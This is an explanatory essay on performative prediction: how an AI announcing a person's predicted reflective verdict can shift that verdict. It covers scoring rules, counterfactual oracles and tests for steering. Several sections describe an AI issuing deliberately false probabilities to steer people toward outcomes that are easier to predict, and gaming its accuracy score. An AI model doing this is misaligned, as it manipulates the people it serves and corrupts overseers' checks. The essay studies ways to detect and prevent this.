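The correct announcement is then q itself, so an accurate private prediction stays accurate when the AI publishes it. The second experiment supports this, since viewers who saw the unaltered prediction gave almost the same average rating as those who saw none. In the joke experiment, unaltered predictions lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars, though participants rated the comparison jokes last and may have been in a different mood by then. If the AI starts one star too high and corrects itself fully each time, its error falls to 0.35 stars, then 0.12, then 0.04.

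These are averages over many people. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the alteration and a participant's response ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of the negative correlations may be noise, since each participant saw only 40 predictions. But if Fred is contrary, an AI that applied the average slope to him would correct its announcement in the wrong direction.

### Predictions of conduct and values

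Asking people to predict what they will do can change what they do. In an experiment that the psychologist Steven Sherman published in 1980, a caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half predicted that they would. When a different caller made the real request a few days later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't.

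The predictions were far too optimistic about how people would otherwise have behaved, but making them led people to behave partly as predicted. Sherman's result can't be used to estimate the slope of R, because people made their own predictions and weren't told different figures. But it suggests that an AI could change Fred's verdict just by interviewing him about his mother, before announcing anything. His verdict may well shift towards the answer that sounds more admirable, as volunteering does.

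In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people who had exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. An AI used the messages to predict how each person would answer a 57-question survey of values. Participants compared its predictions with their own answers and read its reasons. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Some participants praised it as a "third-person mirror", while others objected that it read too much into passing remarks or overlooked their culture.

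In a later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), the researchers report that five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's portrait of their values to the one from their own survey answers. They conclude that the AI reshaped how participants saw themselves. That is plausible, but the study had no control group and didn't randomly alter the portraits, so it can't show how much a different portrait would have changed participants' views of themselves. Participants might also have preferred the AI's portrait because it was more accurate.

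The AI also made systematic mistakes. It tended to overestimate how much people valued directing their own lives and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. If Fred believed such a portrait, he might come to think his promise to his mother mattered less to him than it did. A million people reading similar portraits could all shift in the same direction.

### From polls to Fred's verdict

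In the randomized experiments on policies, shows and jokes, the average slopes range from 0.06 to 0.35, well below 1 and far from −1. For a gradual answer, such as a percentage or a number of days of care, a reasonable first guess is therefore a mild bandwagon response. Correct announcements would then usually be stable, and each full correction would reduce an error to about a third of its size or less. The guess is much less safe for a decision with a cut-off, where expecting a particular outcome can influence people more than the announced figure does.

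None of these experiments told people that a figure was their own wiser judgement and that an AI was about to act on it. Greater trust in the source would probably make the response steeper. Strong prior views should make it flatter, and Fred surely has stronger views about his mother than about a sitcom. Knowing that the AI will act might make him resist the verdict, or persuade him that the matter is settled. The evidence doesn't show which of these effects would matter most.

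Researchers could get closer with an experiment. They could ask 400 residents how they would divide a small real fund, and have an AI predict the share each would give to flood defences after reading about them for a month. They would then tell each resident the prediction, with ten percentage points randomly added or subtracted, and say that the AI will spend the money according to residents' considered answers. A month later, they would collect those answers. The slope would be the difference between the two groups' average answers, adjusted for the original predictions, divided by the 20-point difference in what they were told. If the adjusted answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% range would be about 0.2 either side of the estimate, which is enough to distinguish a slope of 0.35 from a slope of 1.

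The researchers would have to mislead residents about the residents' own values, though only for a month and over a small sum. They would also be measuring how people react after a month of reading about floods, while the AI needs to know how people would react after thinking for as long as they like.

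## Keeping the predictor from steering the verdict

Even when repeated correction would lead to a correct announcement, an AI trained to be accurate may announce something else. When its announcements can change a person's verdict, it can reduce its errors by bringing its prediction closer to the verdict or by influencing the person so that the verdict comes closer to its prediction. The second is steering, and the usual ways of scoring predictions reward it.

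### When a false announcement scores better

A scoring rule grades a forecaster on the probability announced and on what happens afterwards. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q can't expect a better score than by announcing q. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper. If the forecaster announces p, the loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

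q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the announcement is, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, which is greatest when q is 50%. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the first term, so they do best by announcing q.

Suppose an AI announces the probability p that Fred would, on reflection, keep his farm. Fred then actually takes a year to think, so the AI's developers can score the prediction against his verdict. Because Fred is inclined to believe the AI, announcing p makes the true chance that he keeps the farm 0.4 + 0.4p. The correct announcement is 2/3, since it equals the chance it produces, but it doesn't have the lowest loss.

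| Announced chance | True chance | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If the AI announces that Fred will certainly keep the farm, it is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to its loss. But the announcement also makes Fred easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.062. An AI that minimises expected loss, taking its own influence into account, would therefore make the false announcement. The slope here is 0.4, not much steeper than the 0.35 in the joke experiment.

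A predictor can steer by understating a chance as well as by exaggerating it. Suppose Fred is mildly contrary, so that announcing p makes the chance 0.9 − 0.4p. The correct announcement is 64.3%, but the predictor's loss is lowest if it announces 61.1%, because understating the chance raises the actual chance to 65.6%, a little further from an even split.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no other proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule, and any correct announcement that leaves every outcome possible, people could respond in a way that makes a false announcement score better. This holds even when the response is mild and there is only one correct announcement. They also showed that, under fairly weak conditions,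 if smooth responses are drawn at random, the chance that such a correct announcement scores best is zero.

The formula for squared error shows why. The term (p − q)² is lowest when the announcement is correct, so a small change in p hardly affects it. But the same change also moves q, which changes the uncertainty. If the AI raises its announcement about the farm from 2/3 by one percentage point, its loss from error grows by about 0.00004 and its loss from uncertainty falls by about 0.0013. Moving the announcement slightly away from the correct value in one of the two directions always lowers the total loss, unless nobody reacts or the chance is exactly 50%.

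For squared error, a response with slope s, and a best-scoring announcement that isn't 0 or 1, the size of the error is given by

p − q = s(p − ½).

If an AI steers, the 80% it announces would be about 4 points too high with a slope of 0.135, as in the poll experiment, and about 10 points too high with a slope of 0.35.

As the slope gets steeper, the prediction error shrinks but the AI steers the verdict further. Suppose the correct announcement is still 2/3 but Fred believes almost anything the AI tells him, so the slope is 0.9. The AI does best by announcing 100%, which raises the true chance to 96.7%. Checking its predictions against the verdicts would show an error of only 3.3 points, even though the AI had pushed Fred's chance 30 points above the correct figure.

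If there are only two outcomes, such as keeping or selling the farm, designers who know a limit on the slope can write a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule must penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, and that this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI trained this way might predict very badly near 1/2.

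If Fred could also rent the farm out, there would be three outcomes, and no proper scoring rule could make the error as small as the designers liked. For small amounts of influence, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five outcomes and squared error. Across 948 usable random responses, the average distance between the best-scoring announcement and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about what an AI would produce by overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7.

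Even a rule that makes announcements accurate can favor one correct announcement over another. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the prediction in such a way that 10%, 60% or 90% would each be correct if announced. The example's rules, which make announcements nearly accurate, lead the AI to announce about 10% or about 90%, never 60%, and the choice doesn't depend on whether the bank is sound.

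A year earlier, Chan (2022) had tried adding audits in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The forecaster's expected penalty grows with the distance between the announced chance and what the chance would have been without the announcement. Suppose Fred has a 2/3 chance of keeping the farm if he hears nothing, and the expected penalty is k/2 times the squared distance between the announcement and 2/3. The forecaster's best announcement then falls from 100% without audits to 76% when k is 1 and 68% when k is 10. It never reaches exactly 2/3, however large k is.

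Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score, paying a fixed fee, and relying on the audit. Honest reporting then becomes the best strategy, but the auditor has to know something about the true chance, and Chan doubts that anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm. An auditor of extrapolated verdicts would also have to know what Fred would have concluded if undisturbed, which is what the AI was built to find out. Chan also treats the private prediction as the honest one, so in the schools example the audit would penalise the AI for announcing the correct figure of 50.8% instead of its private prediction of 52%.

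### Choosing the prediction with the outcome held fixed

The announcement affects the loss both as the prediction and as a cause of the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that adjust only the prediction, such as repeated correction. If the AI starts by announcing 100%, its next announcements are 80%, 72% and 68.8%, approaching 2/3.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson explain how to build the same restriction into gradual training. A training program normally calculates how the loss would change if the prediction changed slightly, then moves the prediction in the direction that lowers the loss. A stop-gradient makes the program treat the true chance as a constant in that calculation. For the farm, the full calculation at 2/3 gives a slope of −0.13, so training raises the announcement towards 100%. With the stop-gradient, the slope is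 zero and the announcement stays at 2/3.

Training on historical records has a similar effect, because the AI's predictions can't alter those records. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) lists several ways steering could still arise. The AI may have learned to search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. An AI trained only on history may behave differently once it is in use and can tell that its predictions affect outcomes. Selection can also favor steering even if no training step rewards it. If ten companies sell verdict predictions and customers keep the most accurate, the companies that survive may be those whose customers follow the predictions. Treutlein and Hudson give a similar example within a single laboratory, where developers try many training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss over a long run.

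Holding the outcome fixed doesn't stop the AI from affecting people, either. It removes the incentive to pick one correct announcement over another, but the AI still settles on one, and which one depends on where it started. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a system looking for a correct announcement may influence the world to find one. If Fred is contrary, so that no plain announcement is correct, the AI might word its announcement in a way that stops him being contrary.

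### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's loss into two parts. The first is the loss it would have if people kept behaving as they did under the old model, and reducing it is learning. The second is the change in loss from people reacting to the new model, and reducing it is steering.

Suppose the AI has been announcing 2/3 for Fred's farm and switches to 100%. If his chance of keeping it stayed at 2/3, the loss would rise from 0.222 to 0.333, so the AI has learned nothing. But Fred reacts, and that takes 0.133 off the loss:

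0.20 = 0.333 − 0.133.

The improvement on 0.222 comes entirely from steering.

A model that has stopped changing under retraining can therefore be far from the one with the lowest loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that it can even be the worst model available, by an arbitrarily large margin. Something similar can happen with a single forecast. Suppose the chance that Fred keeps the farm is 0.125 + 0.75p, where p is the announced chance. The correct announcement, 50%, is stable, but its expected loss of 0.25 is higher than that of any other announcement. Announcing 100% makes the chance 87.5% and halves the loss to 0.125, and announcing 0% does equally well.

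Miller and colleagues work out when developers can minimise the loss directly, by anticipating how people will react, instead of retraining until the model stops changing. This makes sense for a lender or a website that wants the smallest possible loss. It would be a mistake for an AI predicting Fred's verdict, because the AI would gain accuracy by pushing Fred from evenly divided to nearly certain, and it would score the same whichever way it pushed him.

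### Setting predictors against each other

Designers could ask the AI what would happen under each option and leave the choice to Fred. He asks how likely he would be, after a year, to endorse hiring a night carer for his mother, and how likely to endorse the care home. He will follow whichever plan the AI gives the higher probability. The true probabilities are 50% for the carer and 25% for the home. The developers score the AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens, so scores nearer zero are better.

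If the AI reports both figures honestly, Fred hires the carer, and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If it puts the carer at 20% instead, Fred chooses the home, whose result is easier to predict, and the AI's expected score improves to −0.56. Since Fred doesn't hire the carer, nobody tests the 20% figure. Hudson takes these figures from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such misreporting when there is one predictor and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

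Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Fred judges each plan by the more favorable prediction. If both predictors put the carer at 20%, he chooses the home, and each predictor's reward is zero because their scores are equal. If one of them instead reported the true 50%, Fred would hire the carer. The honest predictor's expected score would be −0.69 and its rival's −0.92, so the honest one's expected reward would be about 0.22. An outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by bringing it about. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it.

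The same scoring works for the farm. Suppose the AI announces the average of two predictions, and each predictor is scored by its squared error minus its rival's. The uncertainty term cancels, and each predictor does best by predicting 2/3, whatever the other predicts. Many small predictors, each scored only on its own squared error, come close to this result. With ten of them, the announcement would be 67.9% and the true chance 67.1%.

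In Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment, training on the competitive score improved the predictions and the decisions. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than just taking away the incentive to manipulate. But Hudson assumes in the main proofs that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Two copies of one AI might be wrong about Fred in the same way, and competition between them wouldn't expose the error. The predictors would also be competing to predict what the real Fred thinks after a year with the carer, which is only a stand-in for the idealized Fred's verdict.

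### Accurate predictions that do harm

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by whether it stays accurate after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this test and still harm patients. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor was growing, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

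Suppose half the patients have slow tumors, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumors, and 50% of them survive with radiotherapy and 30% without. The model separates groups with survival rates of 70% and 50% before the change, and 70% and 30% after it. A common measure of performance is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. That chance rises from 0.60 to 0.70, while a fifth of the patients with fast tumors die who would have lived with radiotherapy.

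van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with a whole class of models, however accurate they were on past data. An improvement in that measure isn't always bad news, and a decline isn't either. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating its high-risk patients, a successful treatment makes those patients more like everyone else, and the model's ranking gets worse because they are living longer.

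Comparing the predicted rates with the real ones would have caught the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients when only 30% of them now survive. The paper also proves, for the same simple kind of model, that if the predicted rates match the real ones both before and after doctors use the model, then it has changed nothing and is useless for deciding on treatment. Doctors want predictions to change outcomes, but for an AI that is supposed to find out what Fred wants, the ideal prediction holds equally well whether or not he hears it.

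Steering the verdict can also keep people from discovering that the prediction was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that rules out life support for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some stem-cell transplant recipients. If the equipment improves and could now save these patients, nobody finds out, because they never receive it. Similarly, an AI that always tells a town it wouldn't want a new clinic may never learn how residents would have felt about having one.

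### Influence on the hypothetical person

An AI whose goal is defined by a hypothetical person's output has a motive to steer that output, which determines how well the AI does. Under the goal Christiano defined in 2012, the person never hears from the AI and exists only in a mathematical definition, which seems to leave the AI no way to interfere.

A commenter on the proposal thought the AI might be able to influence the person through what the commenter called acausal control. The AI can't send the person a message, but the person may work out what the AI would do, and the AI's choices affect the answer. For example, the hypothetical Fred might simulate the AI and discover that it will cooperate only if he gives it a goal that is easy to reach. The commenter came to think this was a strong argument against the whole approach, whatever kind of output the person produced.

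Another commenter replied that the AI doesn't control a program that takes no input from it. This commenter said the program containing the hypothetical person should take no input at all and should not run the AI, or any other dangerous AI, inside itself. Christiano answered that people who had become powerful enough inside the program would let the AI in, because that is how they would control it. The second commenter then said that the AI is supposed to affect how high the final number is, but shouldn't affect the people who decide what the number measures. The first commenter thought this precaution was sensible but that those people might drop it later, for instance by partly simulating the AI to see how it would behave under different goals. The second commenter accepted this.

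So the reply works as long as the hypothetical people don't look at the AI, but they have good reasons to look. To decide, an idealized Fred needs to know whether the AI will send a car tomorrow or wait a month. Designers could give him a fixed description of how the AI will carry out each answer, written before the AI is switched on. The AI's later choices then couldn't change what he reads. But the description might be wrong, and he might still try to work out what the AI would really do.

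A simpler danger is that the AI can change the verdict by changing the real Fred, if it extrapolates from him as he is each year. A man with fewer interests and more regular habits is easier to extrapolate from. Designers can prevent this by extrapolating from a record of Fred made before the AI began work, but then in ten years the AI will still be acting for the man he was when the record was made.

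In later comments, Christiano discussed asking people in the futures an AI might create how well things had gone. He admitted that people who regretted part of their past might not report it, because undoing it would mean they had never existed. Fred may be in a similar position if the AI has steered him. If it persuaded him to keep the farm and he has been happy there for five years, his approval is weak evidence that he would have chosen to keep it without the AI's influence.

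### Tests for steering

The most direct test compares people who hear their predicted verdicts with similar people who don't. Suppose 400 farmers face Fred's choice and react as he does, and two-thirds of them would keep their farms without hearing a prediction. If the AI tells a randomly chosen half that they will certainly keep their farms, about 80% of that half will do so. The gap of 13 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so researchers would probably detect it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier comparison for hospitals, using decisions that doctors made without seeing an AI's prediction or despite a poor one. But people who ignore an AI may differ from those who listen to it, so random assignment is safer.

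A gap between the groups shows that the announcement influenced people, but correct announcements influence people too. To find out whether the AI is steering, researchers should estimate the response function separately, use it to calculate the correct announcement, and compare that with what the AI announced. In this example, they would find that the correct announcement was 67%, while the AI announced 100%.

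Errors that grow as announced predictions get further from 50% are another warning sign of steering, though ordinary overconfidence produces the same pattern. Developers can distinguish the two by also asking for predictions that nobody will hear. Overconfidence would show up in those too, but an AI can't steer the verdict with a prediction nobody hears. It could still exaggerate these predictions to disguise its steering, but it would then score worse on them.

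Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's check for stability needs no comparison group. Researchers collect verdicts under the current announcements and ask whether a different prediction would have fitted them better. If 80% of farmers keep their farms after hearing "100%", "80%" would have fitted better, so the AI fails. An AI that steers verdicts by switching from one correct announcement to another would pass. The newspaper's AI would also pass if it announced a 90% chance of a bank run.

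Comparing verdicts can also miss a change in how people reach them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. Fred might have kept the farm after weighing his reasons, but now keeps it because the AI told him he would. Researchers could test for this by giving people a new fact that should matter, such as a daughter's decision to take a job in the city. If those who heard the announcement change their minds much less often than those who didn't, they are probably relying on the AI's authority.

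There is only one Fred, so designers have no group to compare him with. They can simulate him twice, once with the announcement and once without, but they have to use a model that they train and score separately and that had no part in choosing the announcement. Otherwise, an AI that has learned to steer Fred could also supply the evidence that he would have reached the same verdict without the announcement.

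## Deciding whether to publish the verdict, withhold it or allow a veto

Once an AI has worked out that Fred would, on reflection, sell his farm, its designers have to decide whom it should tell. The AI could sell the farm without telling him, tell him before selling it, or tell him and let him refuse. It could also tell one other person, who checks the verdict on everyone's behalf.

### The case for silence

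If the prediction stays private, the designers don't have to estimate how Fred would react to it.

Yudkowsky had other reasons for withholding the verdict. He guessed that an AI that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, "would hurt us", because people should work out their own philosophies. People who disagreed with the verdict might also talk themselves out of a good answer they would otherwise have reached. He also did not want people to defer to the verdict. He thought it had no moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to move his own opinions towards it.

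He also wrote that he would like to know that the AI had taken his choices into account, but without understanding the process well enough to be tempted to manipulate his extrapolated vote. Suppose a town learns that its AI gives more weight to strong wishes. A man who would quite like the school roof mended could spend the year making himself angry about it so that his wish would count for more.

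Withholding the verdict protects the prediction only until the AI acts, because its actions are evidence of the verdict. Suppose Fred thinks his verdict is equally likely to be "keep" or "sell". He knows that the AI sells 90% of farms when the verdict is "sell" and 30% when it is "keep", since banks sometimes call in loans even on farms the AI would otherwise keep. If his farm is sold, he can infer a 75% chance that his verdict was "sell". If the AI then sells his tractor and lets his grazing rights lapse, and each of these is as strong evidence as the sale of the farm, the chance rises to 96%.

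Yudkowsky also hoped that any AI people chose to live under would act through a few background rules that people could learn and predict. But people who can learn the rules can also infer much of the verdict behind them. Withholding the verdict therefore only delays the announcement loop, though a delay may be enough if the AI acts only once.

### Predicting a world in which nobody reads the answer

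Designers who do intend to publish can still train the AI to predict as if nobody will read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and this one works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer.
2. A random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it.
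3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle is rewarded only for erased answers, so it does best by giving the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. An erased answer can't influence F, so the oracle has no incentive to use its answer to steer F. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

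Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on the ones people read. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct for this company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle was not trained to find it.

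An oracle predicting verdicts would make the same mistake. It would predict 52% approval for the schools whose approval falls when people hear about it, and publishing that prediction would reduce approval to 49%. It would also ignore the effects of enactment, because a verdict has to be read before anyone can carry it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment during the erasures. To learn how people come to see the sale of their farms, designers would sometimes have to sell a farm without looking at the verdict, and few farmers would agree to that.

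The operators also must not put a question whose answer was erased to a second oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions provide only 100 chances to learn.

The design is better suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. For example, the warning "If nobody intervenes, Fred will sell and regret it" is useful because Fred can make it false. The oracle's answer is also safe to publish if hearing it wouldn't change which answer is best.

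### The case for publishing

If the AI tells Fred the verdict and its reasons, he can correct any mistakes, such as counting the rent from a field he gave to his sister years ago. He can also consent to the sale, which he can't do if he doesn't know about it.

Yudkowsky defended a strong version of this for dealings between people. He thought that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He wrote that people are bad at extrapolating one another and too ready to interfere in someone's life for that person's own good.

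Yudkowsky didn't extend the rule to AI. His counterexample is a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway when Fred insists. He thought that giving Fred such a genie could be morally close to murder. That is a reason not to do whatever Fred demands, but it doesn't justify acting over his objection. Designers can let Fred veto the AI's actions without making it grant his dangerous wishes. They also have reason to distrust the AI's extrapolation, which they can't check directly.

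A veto gives more weight to leaving things as they are. If Fred were contrary, he would refuse whatever the AI proposed, and if he always believed the AI, he would never refuse. In either case, we would learn little about the farm from his answer.

### The Last Judge

Designers can have one person check the verdict without publishing it, so the public can't react to it before the AI acts. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome beforehand and answer only 1 or 0, for yes or no. Arbital adds that the designers should learn nothing else if the answer is 0, and suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if it is.

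The judge might veto a good outcome because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects any future, however good, to contain something that would horrify people today. But someone has to look at the outcome to catch a disastrous mistake in the AI's design.

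A single yes or no gives the judge little power over the result, but repeated vetoes can let the judge practically choose it. Suppose the designers produce a new extrapolation after each veto, and each extrapolation has a 10% chance of favoring the judge's own plan. A judge who rejects everything else gets that plan 10% of the time with one extrapolation, 27% with three and 81% with sixteen.

Yudkowsky's rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". He would allow about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing among three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 yes-or-no answers. Sixteen attempts would allow four bits. Arbital argues for limiting attempts even if the judge is honest, because after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

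Fred could judge his own verdict. Repeated vetoes would then be less troubling, because it is his farm. But if the AI keeps revising its proposal until he accepts, it carries out his decision instead of his extrapolated verdict.

### Saying less, or acting in stages

The AI's designers could publish their method and keep the verdict private. Arbital argues that people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how to find it, especially before they know the result. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron wouldn't let each other program a figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence. A town could debate how much weight the method should give to strong wishes. But agreeing to a method is weaker than agreeing to its verdict, and a precise description of the method would help people manipulate it.

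The AI could also announce a range. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Publishing that range could make it wrong. If people respond to its midpoint with the slope of 0.135 from the poll experiment, so that R(P) = 0.80 + 0.135(P − 0.5), agreement rises to 84%. A published range of 82% to 87% would be correct. A wider range is more likely to be right, but a range that includes the cut-off for acting doesn't help the AI decide whether to act.

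The safest choice is often to enact the verdict in stages that people can reverse. Intensive care doctors do something similar in a time-limited trial, which *Admission to intensive care* describes as an agreement to treat a patient for a fixed period and then continue or withdraw treatment depending on how the patient responds. The delay makes the prognosis clearer and gives the family time to think. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* adds that the trial's goals, length and criteria for reassessment should be set before treatment begins.

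For Fred's mother, the AI could book six weeks in the care home and keep paying the rent on her house. Before she went, she and Fred would agree on what would count as failure, such as losing weight or asking to go home on most days. Afterwards, the AI would extrapolate again from Fred, who would by then have seen how she lived there. Fixing the criteria first stops the AI from extending the trial until the family gets used to it. People tend to leave things as they are, so she should go home at the end unless she and Fred decide that she should stay.

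### A patient who can't hear the verdict

Doctors already act on verdicts that someone else has to work out. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no advance directive, a document stating her wishes for such a situation, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

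Her doctors could consult a language model trained on her own writing and records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends this idea, though the team hasn't yet finished a prototype. They want the model to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. Its prediction would therefore be an extrapolated verdict.

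*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested simpler models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. The models predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than the participants' partners did. But the survey asked about a hypothetical emergency, so the result doesn't show how well the models predict choices that will be acted on. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* also separates the question of what a patient would have decided from the question of whether doctors ought to do it, and a more accurate model helps answer only the first.

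The usual reason for withholding a prediction doesn't apply to S, because she can't hear it and so can't react to it. If the hospital acted on the prediction without telling her family, they would find out when the feeding stopped, too late to object.

Telling the family what the model predicts has risks too. Earp and colleagues discuss the worry that relatives would find a number hard to resist, or would feel they had to prove it wrong. They suggest letting families decline to see it, with a presumption in favor of using it if the patient is known to have wanted that. They also think a disagreement with the model could reveal whether relatives are arguing from the patient's wishes or their own. The model should give its evidence as well as a number, so that relatives can judge whether the patient meant what he said. In one of their examples, the evidence is an email about a friend's father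 who couldn't communicate after a stroke, in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

The family could also have a veto. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe three roles that researchers have proposed for a patient preference predictor. Doctors could use its prediction to start a discussion, follow it unless a relative objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that most of the people interviewed, who had experience making decisions for patients, supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. The paper suggests a family veto as one possibility.

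Whether a veto improves accuracy depends on which predictions relatives object to. Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time about a choice between two treatments, and relatives object to 40% of its wrong predictions and 10% of its right ones. Switching to the other treatment whenever they object raises accuracy to 75%. If they object to 20% of the right predictions instead, accuracy falls to 68%. In S's case, either her husband or her parents would object whichever treatment was predicted, so the veto rule would leave the doctors without a decision.

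A time-limited trial would have helped in the first weeks, while the doctors were learning whether S might recover. After six months, they might learn more about her prognosis from another trial, but not about her wishes. Stopping the feeding is also the only step that nobody can reverse.

The best time to publish the prediction would have been before S fell ill. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have the model draft an advance directive, which people could edit or approve while they are still able to decide. Funer and Hempeler stress that a directive is an act of will, while a prediction is only evidence of what someone would choose.

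But a healthy S can react to the draft. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people decide whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, then showed them an AI's recommendation and reasons. The recommendation matched the person's choice in 56 of the 75 cases. In 9 of the other 19, the person then agreed with the AI. The headline figure of 86.7% agreement includes those nine. The AI may have reminded people of something that mattered to them or simply persuaded them, and the study had no comparison group that could show which.

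S should therefore write down her own choice before she sees the AI's draft, and her doctor should keep both and ask her again a few weeks later. If she still prefers the AI's draft and signs it, the doctors will be following her own decision, even if the AI helped her reach it.
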